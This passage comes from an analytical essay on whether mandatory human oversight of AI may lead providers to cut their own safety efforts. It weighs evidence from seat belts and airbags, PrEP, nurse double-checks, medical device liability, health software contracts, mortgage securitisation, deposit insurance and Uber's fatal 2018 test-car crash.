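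Motor racing gives drivers an exceptionally strong reason to use any extra safety to go faster. The Fraser Institute cites a 2010 study of what happened after NASCAR, the American stock car series, made a head and neck restraint compulsory. Accidents per race went up but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, so counting accidents alone would have made the restraint look like a failure.

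### From drivers to carmakers

An AI provider subject to an oversight rule meets the conditions for a large offset. It knows about the rule, it saves money by testing less, and it is free to do so unless a customer or another rule prevents it. But drivers risk their own lives and mostly judge risk by feel, while a provider risks damages and lost sales and can calculate those risks. Crash statistics can't show whether these differences make a provider's offset larger or smaller, so it would be a mistake to apply a figure from the table to software.

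A reviewer with a better AI system is a closer match for the driver with new brakes. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less time on each application when their AI was more accurate, as one would expect from the brake studies.

None of the studies above measured whether carmakers built less safe cars when policy relied more on drivers, which is the relevant question for the hypothesis about providers. But American policy did rely heavily on drivers until 1966. There were no general federal standards for car design, and safety campaigns, many with the industry's support, treated accidents mainly as a problem of driver error that education and policing could solve. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) argued that this emphasis let manufacturers escape responsibility for dangerous designs.

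Congress authorised federal standards in 1966, and the first ones for new cars took effect in 1968. Designs changed quickly. Energy-absorbing steering columns, for example, were rare in American cars before the 1967 models and standard in nearly all new ones a year or so later. So carmakers could have built safer cars at least somewhat earlier than they did, as the hypothesis would predict.

It is still not clear that carmakers held back because they were relying on drivers. Buyers may have been unwilling to pay for safety or unaware of its value. Carmakers were also already doing something about safety, since Ford had advertised a package of safety features in 1956 and several states required seat belts before the federal government did. Liability changed at about the same time. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that General Motors had no duty to design a car that protected people in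 a collision, and in 1968 another federal appeals court ruled that it did. Any of these could account for part of the change in design. The episode is good evidence that product standards can make manufacturers act, but much weaker evidence that the focus on drivers had stopped them from acting.

A later dispute shows more directly what carmakers wanted. In 1984 the US Department of Transportation ordered them to phase in airbags or belts that fasten automatically. It promised to drop the order if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate laws requiring people to wear ordinary belts. The carmakers then paid for a campaign in favour of such laws. Many states passed one, but too few of the laws met the department's conditions, so the order stayed in force. By 1990 a new car needed either airbags or automatic belts, though the law didn't require airbags specifically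 until the 1998 model year. The airbags in Winston and colleagues' study were therefore not purely a response to demand.

Car manufacturers spent money to get laws that required more care from users instead of safety equipment in the car. Their argument was reasonable, since a seat belt that people wear saves more lives than an airbag alone. The regulator had also explicitly offered this exchange, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act contains no such offer.

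## Medicine: patients, second checks and device makers

Research on car safety mostly covers the people a rule protects. Medical research covers patients, nurses who check each other's work, and companies that sell devices and software to doctors. Those companies are the closest parallel to an AI provider, because a trained person stands between their product and the patient.

### Patients after a vaccine or a preventive drug

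Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancers, and many countries vaccinate girls against it before they become sexually active. Some people feared that the vaccine would encourage riskier sex. *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes*, a systematic review from 2025, concludes with moderate certainty that vaccination probably does not increase sexual activity.

The review used infections that the vaccine doesn't prevent as a proxy for sexual activity, much as the seat belt studies looked at pedestrian deaths. Its individual estimates are very imprecise. In one cohort of about 1,400 girls, the vaccinated group had 0.68 times the chlamydia rate of the unvaccinated group, but the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 7.71, so the result is consistent with a rate anywhere from 94% lower to nearly eight times as high.

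Questionnaires give more mixed results. *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* followed 2,989 girls, about 15% of those invited. Vaccinated girls had 19% higher odds of being sexually active, and the gap widened over time. They were less likely to use condoms with a steady partner but reported slightly fewer partners. They were also more likely to drink alcohol and use contraceptives, so the two groups probably differed in ways unrelated to the vaccine.

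The evidence of a change in behaviour is stronger for pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug that people take to avoid catching HIV. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* summarises two reviews with different results. One covered 18 studies of several groups, including couples in which one partner had HIV, and found no link between the drug and risky behaviour. In the other, most of the 16 studies of men who have sex with men found more sex without condoms.

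One likely reason is that most studies in the first review were randomised trials, whose participants knew their pill might be a placebo. In the second review, everyone knew they were taking the real drug. The reviews also covered different populations, which may matter as much. Ortblad, Stalter and colleagues (2019), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation*, studied heterosexual couples in Kenya and Uganda in which one partner was HIV-positive, and found no such change.

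Where behaviour does change, the change can be large. In *Low use of condom and high STI incidence*, 78% of PrEP users reported using condoms less, compared with 41% in an earlier cohort. Infection rates are harder to interpret. One study the paper cites found that sexually transmitted infections rose from 48 to 84 per 100 person-years after people started PrEP, but part of the increase came from more frequent clinic visits. *Questioning risk compensation*, a 2024 Danish study, reports that condom use fell and infections rose as PrEP spread, but it is unclear whether PrEP caused either change.

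The same study estimates that PrEP is more than 99% effective against HIV. By the arithmetic used earlier for reviewers, exposure to HIV would have to become about a hundred times as frequent to cancel that protection. But PrEP does not prevent syphilis, so any drop in condom use increases the risk of catching it. Something similar could happen with AI if a provider cuts all its testing because doctors reliably catch one kind of error. The errors that doctors miss would then increase, with nothing to offset them.

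None of this shows what a company would do, since patients risk their own health. But the placebo problem also applies to study design. Providers know whether the law requires a reviewer, so a trial that left them unsure whether anyone would check the output could miss most of the substitution.

### When a second nurse checks the first

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain high-risk drugs before a patient receives them, which is a small-scale oversight requirement. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review did not establish whether the second check was independent.

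*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose alone. In a primed check, the first nurse indicates the expected answer and the second confirms it, but the signature on the chart is the same in both cases.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give about 5,000 doses. Where hospital policy required a double check, only about 1% of doses got an independent one. Nearly all the rest got a "primed" check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Error rates for these doses were about the same whether or not nurses completed the required check. Where the check was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do it. The optional checks were not randomly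 assigned, so the nurses who chose them may have been more careful. But the pattern is what one would expect if a legal duty to review mostly led people to sign off without checking independently.

Other studies also find that staff skip much of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation, the median participant completed one of the seven items in a double check. The most common item was the dose, which 48% checked.

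The studies that favour double-checking are observational, and well-run units may also do many other things that reduce errors. In the intensive care study, the risk of omitted doses was 30% lower for prescriptions that staff had double-checked. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 Italian survey, 25% of the units with fewer errors had a second physician check every prescription, compared with 15% of the units with more errors.

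It is still unclear whether the first nurse takes less care, because these studies mostly count the errors that remain after both nurses have acted. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a nurse working alone makes an error in 5% of doses and that a second nurse would catch 40% of those, leaving 3%. If researchers still observe 5% with two nurses, the second nurse may be catching nothing, or the first nurse's error rate may have risen to 8.3%. The totals fit either explanation, though the number of primed checks makes the first more likely.

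To separate them, researchers would have to randomly assign shifts to have a second check or not, and record what the first nurse had prepared before any second nurse looked at it. Even that study would only describe colleagues on the same ward. The nearest equivalent of a provider would be a drug company that sells two medicines in similar vials and expects nurses to tell them apart, and double-check studies don't measure how companies design their packaging.

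### Do liable doctors make device makers invest more?

Economists have studied device makers more directly through malpractice law. Many American states cap the damages a patient can win for pain and suffering, which lowers the cost to a doctor of harming a patient. Device makers might respond by working harder on safety if their care is a substitute for doctors' care, but they should do less if the two are complements, because the cap gives doctors less reason to pay for safer devices.

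Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, compared medical device patents across states from 1985 to 2005, when 25 states introduced or removed such caps. They found about 14% fewer device patents when a cap was in place, or roughly four fewer a year out of 28 in the median state. The published version, Galasso and Luo (2017), reports the same overall pattern.

In their explanation, a device is worth b − rH to a doctor, where b is the expected benefit to patients, r is the risk of a bad outcome, and H is the expected burden of litigation on the doctor if one occurs. Insurance covers the damages but not the lost time or stress, and the average American doctor spends about 11% of their career with an open malpractice claim.

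The numbers below are invented. The new device helps patients slightly less than the old one but is half as risky.

| | Benefit b | Risk r | Worth to doctor, H = 0.5 | Worth to doctor, H = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old device | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| New device | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

With high liability, the doctor would pay up to 0.10 to switch, which gives the inventor a reason to develop the new device, but with low liability the doctor keeps the old one and the inventor earns nothing. A liability cap encourages invention of devices that are riskier but much more beneficial, because doctors become more willing to try them. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether caps increase or reduce invention overall, but it predicts that they are more likely to reduce it where existing treatments are risky.

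The data fit this prediction. Patents fell substantially in surgery and orthopaedics, where about 20% of doctors face a claim each year, but changed little in dentistry and optics, where fewer than 3% do. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments didn't respond to the caps. When Texas and Ohio dropped their caps, device patents rose by about 48 a year in Texas and 63 in Ohio, relative to comparison states.

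So greater liability for doctors seems to have increased invention by others. This is the best evidence in medicine that the two kinds of care can be complements, but there are several reasons not to apply it too directly to AI providers.

One is that the caps may have affected device makers themselves, since most applied to injury lawsuits in general, including those against manufacturers. Galasso and Luo reply that federal law blocks state claims against makers of devices that the FDA has reviewed. That is too broad, since in 1996 the Supreme Court allowed such claims over a device that had reached the market through the FDA's quicker route, which most reviewed devices use. They also repeated the analysis without the states whose caps covered only malpractice, and the result held. But those are the states where makers' liability stayed the same, so leaving them out doesn't remove the problem.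 Their better argument is that the devices doctors buy to avoid lawsuits, such as monitors, rarely cause them.

The effect was also surprisingly local. Caps in other states had no clear effect on a state's inventors, except perhaps within 500 km, even though a company that sells across the country should respond to a fall in demand anywhere. Part of the reason is that many of the inventors were doctors. Between 1990 and 1996, about 19% of device patents listed a physician as an inventor, and the fall was statistically significant only for those patents. Some of the fall may therefore reflect doctors losing interest in inventing devices for their own use, rather than device makers responding to changes in their customers' liability. AI providers, by contrast, mostly sell nationally or globally, and few of their customers build the product.

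Patents are also an imperfect measure of safety because they cover new ideas, while a provider's investment in safety is largely testing and correction, which nobody patents. Judging by later citations, the lost patents were of middling importance, and caps had no significant effect on the most cited fifth of patents.

Finally, a cap changes what the doctor pays when something goes wrong, but a doctor used the device both before and after the cap. An oversight rule adds a reviewer and may or may not make that person liable. If it does, the hospital has a reason to demand a more accurate system, but it can do so only if it can tell which system is more accurate. The same condition applies in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

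### Liability for suppliers and manufacturers

Liability doesn't always encourage investment. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines liability further up the supply chain, where American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants faced a sudden increase in the risk of being sued. Innovation in implants then fell sharply, while patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field, showed no significant change.

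A likely explanation is that suppliers could stop selling to implant makers. A chemical company that earns little from implants can avoid the lawsuits by selling its polymers to other industries, which leaves implant makers with less to work with. Similarly, if a company that develops a general-purpose AI model became liable for every hospital product built on it, it might prohibit medical uses in its terms of service instead of making the model safer. The makers of specialist medical tools would then cut back, even though nobody had relaxed the rules that apply to them.

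Lawsuits against device makers have had mixed effects. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo found that sued companies and their competitors in the same device category introduced fewer new products, but patenting didn't slow down. The drop in launches could mean that companies were testing for longer or that they had given up on useful products, and a count of launches can't distinguish the two. Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied large companies in many industries and found that liability costs increased research spending on average.

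### The learned intermediary

In American law, a manufacturer usually has to warn users about its product's dangers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, most states let manufacturers of prescription drugs and many medical devices warn the doctor instead. The doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risks for them and decides what to pass on. If the company warned the doctor adequately, a patient who suffers a known side effect generally can't win a lawsuit by showing that the company never warned them directly. Courts have made exceptions, for example for mass vaccination programmes in which no doctor made an individual decision.

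The doctrine reduces a maker's liability because a professional stands between the maker and the patient, which resembles a legal form of the credit for human intervention. The maker gets this protection only if it warns the professional adequately. The warning must cover the dangers the company knew about or should have known about, which gives the company a reason to look for them. The doctrine mainly concerns warnings and doesn't generally excuse a company that made the product badly. It weakens the incentive to remove a risk the company has already disclosed, but leaves most of the incentive to discover risks.

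Health software vendors took the idea much further. In 2009 Ross Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Kreda, a software designer, argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that vendors had become "virtually 'liability-free'". According to Penn Medicine's account of the article, vendors reasoned that because they couldn't practise medicine, clinicians should be responsible for noticing errors caused by faulty software. The errors included confusing kilograms with pounds when calculating a dose, and deleting warnings about fatal drug allergies. In one case a trauma team noticed that a program had miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls. If the team had missed the error, the hospital would have been responsible for the harm.

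These vendors expected clinicians to find faults that nobody had told them about, whereas a drug company that relies on the doctrine has warned the doctor what might go wrong.

### How the contracts worked

The vendors wrote this position into their contracts through "hold harmless" clauses. A patient who never signed the contract could still sue the vendor, but the hospital had promised to cover the vendor's costs. ONC's *EHR Contracts* (2013), a guide for buyers of electronic health records from the US health technology agency, includes a sample clause that makes the customer pay for any patient's claim "regardless of the cause". The guide warns that such clauses can cover harm from a bug the vendor already knew about, and that the hospital's insurance may not pay. Another sample clause limits the vendor's total liability to the previous twelve months' fees.

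The customer then pays all the damages, like the solely liable doctor in De Chiara and colleagues' model. The vendor's remaining incentive is that customers might pay more for better software. Many contracts weakened this incentive by partly protecting the vendor's reputation: they prohibited hospitals from disclosing faults, even to other hospitals that used the same product.

That makes health software the closest real case to the conditions under which the theory predicts low investment. But Koppel and Kreda's evidence is about contract terms and individual errors. They didn't compare vendors with and without these clauses, or measure what either group spent on testing. The clauses may also have lowered prices, since vendors commonly say they would charge more if they had to accept unlimited liability. Koppel and Kreda accepted that vendors shouldn't pay when users misuse the software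 or when nobody could have foreseen the problem.

### What has changed since 2009

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2010) soon objected to contract clauses that some vendors used to make buyers cover claims for injuries the buyers had done nothing to cause. According to Aller and Weiner's *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts*, the association's paper called these clauses unethical. ONC's 2013 guide suggested mutual clauses instead, under which each side pays for the harm it causes, but buyers had to negotiate for them and some vendors refused to negotiate.

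A 2020 rule has since restricted the gag clauses. Under the August 2026 text in eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, vendors of federally certified health software may not stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experience with it. Customers can report hazards to government agencies and patient safety organisations without restriction, even if the report includes confidential information. Vendors may no longer enforce older clauses that conflict with the rule.

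The rule doesn't mention hold-harmless clauses, so vendors can still pass the cost of lawsuits to hospitals. It restores only the reputational part of the incentive. Certification doesn't guarantee quality either. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* (Apathy, Howe and colleagues, 2022) notes that some certified products failed to meet certain requirements and may have put patients at risk. Some AI vendors now use disclaimers similar to hold-harmless clauses. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a 2026 study of guidance on software that drafts medical notes, cites a warning from Ontario about vendors that disclaim use in "high-risk contexts", a term that covers most of health care.

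Buyers of predictive tools are also about to lose some information. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offers such a tool, for example to warn of sepsis, has had to give users 31 facts about it since January 2025, including how the developer validated it and how well it performs. A deregulatory rule published on 28 October and set out in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) removes that requirement. Its provisions take effect between late December 2026 and 1 January 2027.

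This could be a useful test of the theory. The clinician's role stays the same while buyers learn less about accuracy, so if the theory is right, developers will invest less in the tools whose buyers relied on those disclosures. Tools whose developers still publish the same facts under contract could serve as a comparison group, although those developers probably have the best results to show.

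## Finance: lending standards and bank risk when others bear the loss

Nobody measured whether health software vendors tested less once hospitals had agreed to pay for the harm. Something similar is easier to measure in lending. A mortgage lender decides how carefully to check a borrower and can then sell the loan to investors, who take the loss if the borrower stops paying. Researchers can later judge the quality of those checks by tracking whether each loan defaults, even after the lender has sold it.

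The lender is in roughly the provider's position, and the investors are downstream. Most of the research concerns securitisation, in which a lender or an investment bank pools many mortgages and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. Default rates are a noisy measure of a lender's care because they also depend on the economy. American house prices peaked in July 2006 and fell by 27% over the next five and a half years, according to *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization* (Frame, 2017). As a result, many carefully made loans went bad too. The useful studies therefore compare similar loans from the same period.

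### Mortgages on either side of a credit score of 620

The best-known comparison is in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010). It uses the FICO score, which summarises an American borrower's credit history and usually falls between 500 and 800. According to the paper, investors in subprime mortgages followed a rule of thumb and bought loans more readily if the borrower scored at least 620. Borrowers who score 619 and 621 are almost equally risky. So if lenders take less care over loans they expect to sell, borrowers just above 620 should default more often than those just below it.

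Keys and colleagues had data on more than a million home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors. They focused on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers did not have to prove their income. Investors saw the credit score and loan terms, but only the lender could find out more, for example by asking how stable the borrower's job was. The lender had little reason to pay for those enquiries if someone else would bear the loss.

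About twice as many low-documentation loans went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to those just below. Interest rates, loan size relative to the value of the house, and average incomes in the borrowers' neighbourhoods didn't change at 620. Yet loans just above 620 were 10% to 25% more likely to default within two years than those just below. The gap was between half a percentage point and one point, compared with an average default rate of about 5%.

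Among loans with full documentation, the number of loans jumped at a credit score of 600, but default rates did not differ significantly on either side of that score. If Keys and colleagues are right about the cause, lenders cut back on screening only where investors couldn't see the difference, much as hidden accuracy removes the incentive in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

### Why lenders might have used 620 themselves

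*Securitization and moral hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) argues that the cutoff at a credit score of 620 came from instructions to lenders. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages, told lenders how much checking to do at each score. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked for a basic review above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a "particularly detailed" one below 620. Both companies also built these cutoffs into software that most lenders used, even for loans they meant to keep rather than sell.

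A lender that keeps all its loans could still sensibly follow such a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed check costs 1% of the loan and identifies half of the borrowers who would default, and that defaulters repay nothing. The check saves half the default rate times the loan, so it pays for itself only when more than 2% of borrowers would default. Just above the credit score where the risk is 2%, the lender skips the check and about 2% of its loans default. Just below that score, it runs the check and only about 1% default. The default rate doubles at the cutoff without any moral hazard, because the lender either runs the whole check or skips it.

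The two explanations differ in what they predict about the share of loans that lenders sold. If resale caused the gap in defaults, that share should jump at 620. Keys and colleagues couldn't test this because their main data left out the loans that lenders kept. Bubb and Kaufman used data from 2003 to 2007 that included both sold and kept loans. Loans within the size limit for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are called conforming, and larger loans are called jumbo.

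| Loans and score | Change in default rate at the line | Change in share of loans sold |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming, 620 | Up 3.3 points, from 23.2% | Down 0.6 points |
| Conforming, 660 | Up 2.1 points, from 15.3% | Down 0.2 points |
| Jumbo, 620 | Up 3.4 points | Up 2.0 points, from 80.7% |
| Jumbo, 660 | Up 3.2 points | No significant change |

Defaults jump at every cutoff, while the share of loans sold hardly changes. The cutoffs also remained in place in 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had shut down.

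In reply, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data that included loans banks had kept. They found an effect in the subprime market for low-documentation loans, where both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them changed at a credit score of 620. They argue that including loans bound for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hides this effect. Bubb and Kaufman object that the two markets overlapped, since at least 18% of the conforming loans in their data belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to private securitisers at another. They also object to studying low-documentation loans alone, because deciding whether to ask for proof of income is part of screening, and the share of loans without it jumps at 620.

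The two sides also disagree about a natural experiment. Georgia and New Jersey passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 that made investors wary of loans from those states, and both later relaxed them. Keys and colleagues report that the jumps at 620 shrank while the laws were strictly in force and came back afterwards. But the laws also restricted risky lending directly, which could itself have changed defaults. Bubb and Kaufman found no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold.

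Frame's review mostly sides with Bubb and Kaufman. It concludes that securitisation itself probably didn't make screening any laxer than low-documentation lending already was. Lecture slides from autumn 2025 on MIT OpenCourseWare still present 620 as a resale rule. Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case about 620, because lenders had a reason to check less above the line whether or not they sold the loan, so the gap in defaults is a poor measure of moral hazard. Moral hazard may still have been present, since a lender that sold nearly all its loans on both sides of the line could have been careless on both.

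### Sold loans and kept loans

Frame summarises other studies that directly compared sold loans with loans that lenders kept, and their results are mixed. Krainer and Laderman (2014) studied California mortgages and found that sold fixed-rate loans defaulted less often than kept ones, while adjustable-rate loans sold to private securitisers defaulted more often. Elul (2015) found that privately securitised prime loans did worse than others, but privately securitised subprime loans did better.

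Subprime loans that were sold did better than those the lender kept because many investors bought a loan only after the borrower had made payments for a while. Loans that went bad within six months therefore mostly stayed with the lender. When those early failures are excluded, the advantage of sold loans disappears. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2013) found the same at a single large lender.

Buyers could also protect themselves by auditing loans, making the lender buy back any that broke the contract, and ending business with a careless lender, as Fannie Mae did with the subprime lender New Century in March 2007. These remedies have value only while the lender can pay. Large buyers may also get better loans. Frame and two colleagues looked at subprime deals in which Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bought one pool of loans and other investors bought the rest. The pools looked equally risky beforehand,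 but the ones Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought performed significantly better, especially when the seller depended heavily on their business.

A hospital could copy some of this by paying for a scan reader only after a trial period on its own patients. But an overlooked tumour may not come to light for years, and then only if someone goes back to the scan, while a missed mortgage payment shows up within weeks.

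### When sellers must keep a share of the risk

After the financial crisis, Congress tried to restore the incentive with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires companies that securitise loans to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. They may share this risk with the original lender. Regulators issued the detailed rules in 2014, and these took effect for home mortgages at the end of 2015 and for other loans a year later.

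The strength of the incentive depends on which 5% the seller keeps. The regulation allowed a seller to hold either 5% of every security in the deal or the part that absorbs the first losses. In a hypothetical example, a pool of loans is worth $100 million and careful screening costs $0.5 million.

| Losses without and with careful screening | Saving to a seller with 5% of every security | Saving to a seller with the first $5 million of losses |
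|---|---|---|
| $4 million and $2 million | $0.1 million | $2 million |
| $8 million and $6 million | $0.1 million | None |

In the first row, only the seller that takes the first losses has a reason to pay for the screening. In the second row, neither seller does, because the first-loss holding is worthless with or without screening. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI provider that agreed to pay part of any damages.

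The exemptions cover most home loans. A pool made up entirely of "qualified residential mortgages" needs no retained share, and regulators gave that term the same meaning as the "qualified mortgage" in consumer protection law. For a loan to qualify, the lender has to verify the borrower's income or assets and avoid features such as a balance that grows over time. The regulation also counted guarantees from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as meeting the retention requirement while the government controlled the two companies. In 2018 a federal appeals court exempted the managers of many funds that buy corporate loans on the open market, ruling that the managers never own the loans they were supposed to keep a share of.

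For home loans, the rule therefore mainly affects the kind of low-documentation lending that the 620 dispute was about, and little of that lending remained. The stock of privately securitised mortgages fell by almost three quarters between 2007 and 2015, before the rule could affect it.

Commercial mortgages offer a better test because many of them come under the rule. Craig Furfine, an economist at Northwestern University, found in 2020 that after the rule took effect, securitised commercial mortgages were smaller relative to the property's value, the property's income covered the payments by a wider margin, and interest rates were higher. This suggests that sellers became more careful and that borrowers paid for some of that care. However, safer loan terms don't necessarily mean fewer defaults, and something other than the rule may have caused the changes.

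Evidence from before the rule suggests the same. Demiroglu and James (2012), whose work Frame describes, studied deals from 2003 to 2007 and found smaller losses when the lender belonged to the same group as the company that arranged the deal or collected the payments. The difference came entirely from the half of deals with the most low-documentation loans. Begley and Purnanandam (2012) found that deals with a larger first-loss portion performed better than their visible risks implied. But the companies chose these arrangements voluntarily. A lender that knows its loans are good risks little by keeping a stake in them, so the stake may have been a sign of careful screening rather than its cause.

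### Deposit insurance

Depositors who could lose their savings have a reason to avoid reckless banks. Deposit insurance removes much of that reason, so banks face less pressure to be careful. But it also prevents panics, in which depositors rush to withdraw money and bring down sound banks, so it could raise or lower risk overall.

Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2014), in *How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?*, compared 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries. Their main measure of safety is the z-score, which adds a bank's average return to its capital, both as a share of assets, and divides the sum by how much its returns vary. The higher the score, the more unusual a loss would have to be to wipe out the bank's capital.

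From 2004 to 2006, bank z-scores were about 38% lower in countries with generous deposit insurance, after allowing for differences between banks and economies. During the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, they were about 25% higher in those countries. The decrease in normal times was larger than the increase during the crisis, so insurance was associated with more risk overall. In this comparison, a country counts as insured only if it also repaid depositors in full when a bank last failed, so some of the "uninsured" countries did have insurance. The crisis also hit some countries harder for reasons unrelated to deposits, which could explain part of the reversal.

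The harm also depended on supervision. Anginer and colleagues scored each country from 0 to 14 on its supervisors' powers, such as the power to replace a bank's managers. Where supervisors had more of these powers, insurance did less damage in normal times and more good in the crisis. The score counts legal powers, whether or not supervisors used them. Some earlier studies they cite found insurance purely stabilising. Gropp and Vesala (2004), for example, linked it to lower bank risk in the European Union.

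Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to settle the matter, but a cleaner comparison is possible within the United States. Between 1907 and 1917, eight states passed laws to insure deposits in state-chartered banks, while federally chartered "national" banks in the same towns couldn't join. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, compared the insured banks with these national banks and with banks in nearby states without insurance.

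Relative to the comparison banks, insured banks' deposits grew by about 31%, while their cash fell by 3.5 percentage points as a share of assets and their capital by 2.6 points. Part of the gap in cash and capital arose because national banks in the insured states became more cautious, raising their cash by 4.2 points and their capital by 2.1. Two states passed insurance laws in 1909 that went unused until 1911 and 1916. Deposits moved only once the insurance funds began to operate, so a regional boom is less likely to explain the result.

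Calomiris and Jaremski also show how the incentive changed. Uninsured state banks lost deposits when they lent out more of their assets or held less capital, while depositors in insured banks almost stopped reacting to these signs of risk. Most of the extra risk appeared in counties where the First World War had pushed up crop prices and made farm lending look profitable. Without the war years, the relative fall in cash shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.4, but the fall in capital hardly changes. Crop prices collapsed after 1920, every insurance fund stopped paying during the decade, and depositors lost money in every state with a fund except Texas.

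Aldunate (2015) found weaker effects in the same period, comparing three pairs of neighbouring states one year before and one year after insurance began. Insured banks attracted more deposits, but the study found no effect on risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the difference to the small sample. That is plausible, because in their own results the effects on deposits, loans and capital grew over several years, and Aldunate's comparison covered only the first. Insurance was less harmful in Kansas, where joining was voluntary, than in states that made it compulsory.

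Required human review could have a similar effect on AI developers if it reassures buyers. A hospital that knows a radiologist must sign every finding might stop asking the software company for test results, just as insured depositors stopped checking their bank's capital. The company would then lose a reason to invest in safety, even if the radiologist caught no errors and took on no liability.

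### Loan buyers and reviewers

A loan buyer takes over the loss but usually can't repair a bad loan, whereas a reviewer may be able to stop an error but doesn't necessarily bear the cost of those that get through. A radiologist who misses a tumour may get the blame while the hospital's insurer, the software company or the patient bears the loss. Finance therefore provides a fairly clean test of moral hazard, but little evidence on the other reason a provider might cut back on safety, which is that someone downstream will catch its errors. That reason applies even to a provider that pays for every failure, so a rule like the 5% requirement would not address it.

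One part of the mortgage evidence does involve a person reviewing a machine's output. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's software either approved an application or referred it for manual underwriting, in which a person gathered more information and made a judgment. A credit score just below 620 made a referral much more likely. If Bubb and Kaufman are right about the cause, manual underwriting partly explains the drop in defaults below 620.

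Their figures allow an estimate of how well the reviewers screened out bad loans. Of every 100 conforming loans just above 620, about 26.5 defaulted within three years. Suppose that extra review halved the number of loans below the line, as the counts for jumbo loans suggest (1,530 at a score of 619 against 3,238 at 620). The remaining 50 loans, with a default rate of 23.2%, would include 11.6 defaults. Review would have stopped 56% of the bad loans but also 48% of the good ones, which isn't much better than rejecting half the applicants at random. The estimate is crude because the software didn't refer everyone below 620 or approve everyone above it.

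Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also bore the losses on the loans they bought, so they had reason to care about both the software and the review. An AI company that sells scan-reading software to hospitals may neither bear the losses from misread scans nor have any control over the radiologist.

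## Accident reports and the conduct of providers

Loan statistics can show that lenders checked borrowers less carefully, but rarely why. Accident investigators can read a company's design documents and question its engineers, so they sometimes learn what the company expected a person to do when its system failed. They learned this after accidents involving a self-driving test car and an airliner.

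### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch erased the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

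Three design choices then prevented hard braking:

- When avoiding a collision would take very hard or very sudden braking, the software waited one second before acting. It gave the operator no alert when this delay began.
- After the delay, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.
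- Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

The software could still brake in ordinary traffic, but in an emergency the "primary countermeasure" was the operator. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

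Uber had technical reasons for these choices. It feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger, and other drivers had already rear-ended its test cars 25 times in 18 months. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. But Uber solved both Volvo problems within nine months of the crash. It also removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard to reduce an impact even when it could not prevent one.

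Volvo's simulations suggest that, with perfectly working sensors, its system would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. So Uber went without a useful safeguard that it later restored. Uber found no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at up to 25 mph rather than 45, so the other changes might not have been easy at the original speed.

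The clearest sign of substitution is how Uber dealt with jaywalking. It trained operators on a closed course to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators they routinely met such people. Yet the software did not account for pedestrians intending to cross there. Uber had prepared its operators for a known hazard before it prepared the software. Without operators, though, it might not have fixed the software any sooner, since it could hardly have tested an unfinished system on public roads.

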